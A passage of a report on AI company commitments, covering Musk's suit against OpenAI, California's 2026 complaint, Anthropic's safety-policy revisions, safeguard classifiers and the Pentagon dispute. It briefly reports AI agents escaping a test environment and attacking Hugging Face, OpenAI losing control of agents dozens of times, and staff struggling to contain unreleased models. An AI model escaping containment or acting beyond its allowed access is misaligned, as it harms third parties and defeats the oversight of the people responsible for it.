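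OpenAI also argued twice that a donor had no right to sue. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a trust, and a later court allowed a donor to sue when UCLA failed to fill a professorship the donor had paid for. Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases in January 2026 when she ruled that Musk could go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Musk kept the right to sue even though he gave through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a financial firm holds and pays out to charities.

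On May 18, 2026, the jurors found unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. The three-year limit reached back only to August 2021, and Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

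The verdict was advisory, which left the decision to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted it the same day, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune reported. Musk called the ruling a matter of timing and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder (2026)). The judge suggested that he would struggle, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact.

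### A donor and a state official

| | Musk | The attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Right to act | Had to defend it twice in court | Comes with the office |
| What they had to prove | That his gifts created a trust, that OpenAI broke it, and that he sued in time | Nothing in court, because OpenAI needed them not to object |
| Timing | Years after the for-profit arm began | Before the restructuring closed |
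| Evidence | Became public at trial | Stayed mostly private |
| Result | Lost without a ruling on the promise | Nonprofit control and the safety terms |

OpenAI's lawyers could also attack Musk's motive, since he owns a competitor, xAI, whereas an attorney general has no such stake. Even so, Musk failed largely because he sued too late. A donor who gave money on clear written terms and sued within three years might do better, at least in California. The trial also put Brockman's notes and sworn testimony about the 2023 dismissal on the public record, which the officials had not done.

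State officials can act again when circumstances change, and Bonta has done so. The state sued both the Foundation and the company on November 16, 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Bonta writes in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI had agreed in the 2025 memorandum to regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but if Bonta is right, he did not learn what he needed to know from those meetings.

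The safety committee's powers cover model development, so it could have ordered stricter testing before July. But Bonta's claims rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so he could have brought them against a company that had never promised to benefit the public.

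## Models held back under Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 to 2026

Unlike OpenAI's agreement with California, Anthropic's safety policy is voluntary, and the company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy, Anthropic launched one model with costly extra safeguards and later kept another from the public for nine weeks. The company has revised the policy eight times since 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause.

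### How the 2023 policy was meant to work

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, to prevent catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without an AI model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic put Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2 because it had some dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without people.

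For level 3, Anthropic promised to protect a model against theft before training it, and to have safeguards against misuse before anyone used it, including its own staff. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause training or delay the release. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

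The tests had a safety margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute combined with improvements in method) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to raise an alarm while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the alarm at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next. It would then still need 1.5 times as much (6 / 4) to become dangerous.

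Anthropic had difficulty keeping to this. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company found after a year that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed one set of tests to show the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing was too immature to predict one with confidence, and extended the testing interval to six months.

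### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4 would be its first model with level 3 safeguards, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. The company released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 with the ordinary level 2 safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the tests behind the choice of safeguards for each model.

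In the most realistic test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Scores averaged 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

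| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the internet alone | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 is reassuring, above 0.8 is alarming | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

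Opus 4 exceeded the alarming level on only one of these tests, and its result in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. If the internet group's true average had been 20%, the improvement with Opus 4 would have been 3.15 times (63 / 20), which is over the acceptable limit. Deloitte's specialists, who spent three days questioning the models, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of making a weapon, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

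Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for level 3 safeguards. Since October 2024 the policy had required it to make the case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, so doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after releasing its previous model that the next top model would get stronger protection whether or not the tests showed a need. It called the move to level 3 provisional and kept the option of returning to level 2.

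The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, limited how much data could leave its systems at once, and required two people to authorize some sensitive actions.

### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic said that the classifiers on Opus 4 added "only moderate compute overhead" but gave no figure. The best public numbers are for a research version of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that, in a test on 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased compute use by 23.7%. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore answer about 19% fewer requests, a serious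 loss when computing is scarce.

The classifiers soon needed less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a stronger classifier that used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. They then cut its compute use by a factor of 40, mainly by running a light check on every conversation and a more demanding one only on suspicious cases. If the earlier system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add a little under 1%. The new system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

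The policy very probably changed how Anthropic launched Opus 4. Anthropic had published a rule covering the case long before, and the safeguards used computing capacity it could have sold. Without the policy, there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that the model would have had comparable protection at launch. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers. That claim favors the company, but the same post also lists what the policy failed to achieve. The safeguards have also lasted, and in July 2026 Anthropic still promised to maintain them. But Anthropic went ahead with the launch, so the case does not show whether it would have paused if the safeguards had not been ready.

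### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organizations. The model could find flaws in software and write working attacks with little human help, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic would not release the model to the public until it had designed new safeguards, according to Particle News' *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, restricts access to Claude Mythos cyber model*.

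Anthropic intended the limited release, called Project Glasswing, to give defenders of computer systems a head start. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million for open-source software security. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* quotes Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers.

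Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. The partners could find flaws faster than they could check and repair them. A head start of a few weeks was therefore less useful than it sounds, because an attacker with a similar model could still exploit unrepaired flaws.

Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalled that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. The public version, Claude Fable 5, hands the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when classifiers detect a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities. AINews' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with trust-based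 AI access* reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that Anthropic would keep users' data for 30 days. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for widening access. In one test, Mythos had taken 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

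### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve everyone. Outsiders cannot check how many chips it could spare, and $100 million of free usage is weak evidence that it had plenty, since that was only about 0.6% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But a company short of chips, or worried about the cost of running a model, would normally raise the price or limit each customer's usage, whereas Anthropic chose customers by what they would do with the model.

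The announcement was also good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is exceptionally capable. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who suspected this motive, though the article considers the split between a restricted and a public version reasonable. A publicity motive explains the April announcement better than the June launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic already had the attention but still included safeguards that it expected to frustrate paying customers.

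Legal risk is harder to separate from concern about safety, because both motives would lead to the same precautions. A company that sold criminals a tool for breaking into Windows could expect lawsuits. OpenAI, which operates under the same laws, also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models.

The safety policy did not clearly require Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that earlier versions of the policy kept cyberattacks under assessment without making them a formal category, and that Anthropic removed the references to cyberattacks in February 2026. The limited release looks more like the approach in the 2023 policy, which allowed Anthropic to give a small group of vetted users access to dangerous abilities and called for keeping level 3 models'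 data for at least 30 days.

There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that Anthropic would have restricted Mythos Preview even without a written policy. It held back the first Claude in 2022, before it had one. The policy may have shortened the wait, because Anthropic had already learned under it how to build classifiers and vet users. The delay probably cost Anthropic some sales. Its revenue over those nine weeks was roughly $8 billion, judging by its later growth. If a general release would have added 5%, which is a guess, the lost revenue was about $400 million.

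### The promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding protections, including security that could stop a hostile government from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry.

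Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 the company had rejected a similar comparison with other developers, writing that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

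Anthropic's announcement gives further reasons:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, so other companies were unlikely to face the same requirements.
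- Anthropic could not meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers the strongest level of security "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the promise was already conditional. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

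Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. It has no duty to delay when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to go ahead would be strongest. It has replaced its old promise with a list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

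Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund were less critical. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest change to a promise it would not keep. But they faulted the company for letting people believe the promise was binding, and feared that other labs would weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

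Several of the revisions came just before the old wording might have applied.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Dropped its promise to define tests for each level before reaching the one below | It released its first level 3 model seven weeks later |
| May 14, 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to cover any sophisticated insider | It released Opus 4 eight days later |
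| February 24, 2026 | Dropped the pause promise and its lower threshold for AI that does AI research | Two weeks earlier it had said that ruling out the lower threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" |
| April 2, 2026 | Stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit | It announced Mythos Preview five days later |

Some of these changes have reasonable explanations. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model. In March 2025 it added some higher thresholds when it dropped the general promise. Still, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published as Opus 4 launched, shows how critics saw the changes at the time.

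The February change damages the policy's credibility most. Under the old rules, if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one as its models approached it. The company was still examining the danger, and had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model two weeks earlier, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

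As the erosion account predicts, Anthropic kept its promise at level 3, where it says the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", and withdrew it before reaching the higher levels, where it expected the safeguards to be impossible without other companies or governments.

### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

Nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause promise, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said the companies had struggled to contain or control them even in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

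In *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, Faisal (2026) summarizes the options staff were debating: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products to a limited group, or ending the training of more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

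The sources were anonymous, but employees who own shares usually gain from a release, which makes their warnings more believable. Anthropic's answer is also consistent with its 2023 policy, which treated possessing a powerful model as a risk because someone could steal it or it could escape. Under that policy, if a model passed the next safety level during training before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to lock down access to it immediately and consider deleting it. Under the current policy, Anthropic must report on internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and the trust can ask outside experts to review those reports. Employees can cite these rules to demand disclosure, but if they want a halt while rivals keep training, they have to persuade managers to do it voluntarily.

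## Customers Anthropic has turned away

Anthropic's safety policy covers which models it releases, while its terms of service and usage policy cover who may buy them and how they may be used. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to firms controlled from China, and US officials complained that it would not let contractors use Claude for police surveillance. Both refusals came before it rejected the Defense Department's contract terms, and both got much less attention. Anthropic had dropped another limit that summer, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf monarchies.

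### Companies controlled from China

Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that Anthropic already refused to serve customers based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) also forbade users to pass on access to anyone "located in unsupported locations". Both rules depended on where the customer was, so a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in another country.

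On September 4, 2025, Anthropic announced a stricter rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It would no longer sell to organizations whose ownership put them under the control of a country where Claude was unavailable, "regardless of where they operate". The ban includes any company in which firms headquartered in such a country own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese one can therefore no longer buy Claude, nor can its German subsidiary. A startup with 30% Chinese ownership is under the threshold, though the wording about control could still exclude it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that the rule might affect.

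Anthropic's main reason was security. It said that companies under the control of authoritarian governments can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their employees want, and could use Claude to build tools for a hostile military. Anthropic also had a competitive reason. Such companies could use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to improve their own models and compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic.

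Anthropic had banned all customers from training models on Claude's answers since at least 2023. That ban is hard to enforce because a customer who collects answers for training can look much like one who uses Claude a lot, but it is easier to check who owns a customer.

An Anthropic executive discussed the cost of the company's ban on Chinese-controlled firms with the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't check the company's figure. A loss of $300 million a year, or $150 million every six months, would have equaled about 13% of Anthropic's $1.16 billion in revenue for the first half of 2025. It would have been less than 1% of revenue for the first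 half of 2026, though Chinese customers might also have spent more by then. The real loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic could sell some of the computing capacity it freed to other customers.

The rule also matched what Amodei already believed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that he had publicly called for technology sanctions on China, especially after the Chinese lab DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model. In the announcement, Anthropic repeated its call for strong export controls. It would have looked inconsistent if it had sold its best models to Chinese firms while asking the government to keep advanced chips from China.

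Anthropic said the rule was a way to honor its commitment to making AI "advance democratic interests". This commitment is more specific than the company's legal purpose, because someone could want AI to benefit humanity and still think Chinese companies should be able to buy Claude.

### Surveillance by US law enforcement

Two weeks later, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported complaints from two senior Trump administration officials. They said Anthropic had recently turned down contractors for federal law enforcement agencies who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's rules limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with the model.

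The officials suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively based on politics and kept their wording vague so that it could interpret them broadly. One said the company was making a moral judgment about how the agencies did their jobs. Albergotti contrasted Claude with Microsoft Office, whose government users don't have to ask whether they may use Excel to track weapons.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* had banned "any law enforcement application" since 2023, with two exceptions for US agencies. They could use Claude for office work such as accounting, and for tasks that did not impair civil liberties, such as finding missing persons. In 2024 Anthropic also forbade customers to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Investigators rarely ask suspects for consent, so this rule excluded most police surveillance.

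But the 2024 policy also let Anthropic sign contracts with some government customers that adapted the limits to their public mission and legal powers, if it judged the safeguards adequate. Its managers therefore had the authority to make an exception to the rule against the surveillance work, and chose not to. The clause also makes the officials' complaint about selective enforcement hard to assess, because outsiders can't see which agencies have received exceptions.

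Anthropic had just rewritten the law enforcement section of its usage policy. In *Usage policy update* (August 2025), it said that the list of exceptions had confused customers and that the clearer wording did "not change what is allowed or prohibited". The new section, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, took effect two days before the officials' complaints became public.

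Anthropic has since made its limit on surveillance more explicit. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, lists "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" among the banned forms of tracking. Customers also may not use Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, or to improve surveillance software. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarified existing rules, and that the company drew on cases of misuse, some involving surveillance.

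Anthropic's default for other police work is looser than in 2023, when it forbade any police use that was not on its list of exceptions. It now allows any that is not on its list of bans and does not impair someone's civil liberties. It also still has the clause that allows special terms for governments.

Anthropic probably lost little money by refusing. It had agreed to offer its services to government agencies for $1, though contractors would have paid more. In some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work, so a contractor who disliked the limits could not easily switch to a rival. The larger risk was political. Albergotti warned that the company's politics could eventually hurt its government business, and within six months Anthropic was in open conflict with the Defense Department.

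The evidence of Anthropic's motive is better here than for most of the refusals in this history, because it comes from critical officials who had no reason to make the company look principled. Anthropic declined to comment. The officials were anonymous and angry, so they may have exaggerated how often Anthropic refused, but they agreed that its usage policy was the obstacle.

### Money from the Gulf

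*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Anthropic declined investment from Saudi Arabia in 2024, citing national security. An Emirati investment firm did buy some of the Anthropic shares owned by the bankrupt exchange FTX, but that money went to FTX's creditors. The same year, Amodei wrote in an essay that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them.

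In July 2025 Wired obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted this would enrich "dictators" and added, "I'm not thrilled about it." The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his explanation that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for a business to follow.

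His first reason was the amount of money. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it.

His second reason was that competitors were already taking it. In January OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data center project with backing from an Emirati state investor. When President Trump toured the Gulf in May, Altman, Musk and the head of Nvidia went with him, but nobody from Anthropic did. Amodei blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by moving closer to Gulf governments. He would have preferred that the whole industry stay out, but since it hadn't, he thought staying out alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage. Anthropic used the same argument seven months later when it dropped its promise to pause.

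Amodei still required that the investment be "purely financial" and give the investors no leverage over the company. He also opposed building data centers in the Gulf, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control of so much AI hardware. In *So Much for Ethical AI*, a critical article on the website Futurism, Tangermann adds that Amodei saw no harm in selling Claude to customers in the region, as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy and built no data centers there.

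He also described how the limits could fail. An investor who might join the next funding round has "some soft power" even without votes or a board seat, because the company will not want to offend that investor. He worried that the largest investments might be hard to get without conceding "some of these other things".

Within two months, in September, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, among the significant investors in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Gulf sovereign wealth a source of capital the company had previously ignored. Anthropic announced its ban on Chinese-controlled customers the same week.

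In February 2026 Anthropic raised another $30 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, as a co-lead of the round. The Daily Star's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, now valued at $380 billion* reports that the Qatari fund also took part.

These investors have little formal power. Anthropic sold about 7% of the company in its 2025 round, raising $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, and about 8% in its 2026 round, raising $30 billion at $380 billion. The Gulf funds bought only part of each stake, and the co-founders' special share will outvote them once the company is listed. Amodei's worry about future rounds is harder to dismiss, though a listed company can also raise money from the public, which should make it less dependent on any one fund.

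### Which limits depended on a promise

| Test | China-ownership rule | Law enforcement surveillance | Gulf investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise came first | Only a general commitment to democratic interests | Yes, by two years | Only a general view about democracies |
| Wording covered the case | No, earlier rules covered location and not ownership | Yes, but Anthropic could make exceptions | No known written ban |
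| Keeping it was costly | Possibly hundreds of millions in revenue | Little money, but goodwill in Washington | Yes, and Amodei judged the cost too high |
| Similar firms acted otherwise | OpenAI blocked China but had announced no ownership rule | OpenAI's policy allowed more | OpenAI accepted Emirati backing |
| Records give the promise as the reason | Only the company's own statements | Hostile officials blamed the policy | A private memo gives money as the reason for dropping the limit |
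| Restraint lasted | Regional limits still apply | More explicit in 2026 | A year or so |

Of Anthropic's refusals, the China rule is the one that a company with no stated mission might also have made. It makes distillation by rivals harder, reduces legal and security risks, and suits a government that wants American AI to win. But competitors with the same interests had not adopted such a rule, which is the main evidence against this reading. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes an outside commentator who called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. An ordinary company might have kept the revenue until the law forced it to stop. Anthropic's decision to act before its competitors could have come from Amodei's strong views on China as easily as from anything the company had promised. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance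 that Anthropic would have kept selling to these customers if it had made no public commitments.

Commercial motives explain the surveillance refusals less well, because the refusals blocked no competitor and annoyed a government that was also a customer. Anthropic may have feared for its reputation with other buyers or for the loyalty of researchers who dislike surveillance, and its founders might have refused this work even without a policy. But under the policy, a contractor needed an exception, so refusing was easiest for Anthropic's sales staff. OpenAI's policy at the time banned only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to permit legal monitoring by the police. The chance that Anthropic's written policy changed the outcome is probably a little better than even.

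Private records like Amodei's memo would settle more of these cases if they existed. In the memo, the chief executive weighs a principle against the cost of keeping it and chooses the money, as the erosion account predicts. The limit he gave up was unwritten and expensive to keep, while the limit on surveillance was written and fairly cheap. The two cases therefore can't show whether Anthropic kept the surveillance limit because it was in the policy or because it cost little.

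Google's refusals to sell credit-scoring and face recognition software also rested on written rules, and lasted for years. But Google deleted its pledge on surveillance seven months before the officials complained about Anthropic, so the written limit did not last once the company's leaders wanted government work.

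## Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's contract terms, 2025 to 2026

Google deleted its weapons pledge before it signed its main military AI contracts, whereas Anthropic was already supplying the Defense Department when officials asked it to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The limits prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks that a machine carries out without meaningful human control. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

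The most reliable account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27 in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Most of her narrative rests on undisputed facts. Lin ruled mainly for Anthropic on whether the government had punished it unlawfully. She did not rule on whether the limits were wise, and she left the department free to choose another supplier.

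### What the military could do with Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access, through other companies' platforms, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and let it use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. Its terms included the two limits throughout this period.

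The department did not treat Anthropic's limits as a danger. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic became one of the four labs with a two-year prototype contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from a related case, says the department did not object to the limits when it began using Claude Gov.

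The limits existed only in the contract. With ordinary customers, Anthropic relies on the model's training, software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and its usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The company also could not read the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might have had a claim for breach of contract, but it would probably never have found out.

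The limits also allowed the military to use Claude in combat, as long as people made the decisions to fire. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its 2026 bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

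In September 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to add Claude to the GenAI.mil service. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two limits.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department. He says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. According to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the company's view say it offered a written exception for missile defense. A company spokesman called the claim that commanders would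 need its permission to intercept a missile "patently false". Anthropic evidently offered some flexibility, which Michael took as a demand for a veto.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's demand a general rule by ordering officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Michael now had little room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have gone against Hegseth's order.

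Amodei sent Michael a detailed defense of the limits on January 15. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also wrote that the military sees no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, so an exception for missile defense was unlikely to satisfy him. On February 15 Amodei wrote to clear up what he thought was a misunderstanding. The opening of his message, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), suggests that some of Anthropic's intent had been lost in the legal drafting.

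By then both sides were arguing in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national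 defense requires. Using the act would have implied that national defense required Claude, even though Hegseth was also threatening to ban its maker as a risk.

Anthropic refused on February 26. In a public statement, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He told Michael that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reported that the department had called its terms its "best and final" offer. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation soon afterwards.

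Negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei about his latest draft: "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language. The formal papers designating Anthropic a supply chain risk were dated March 3.

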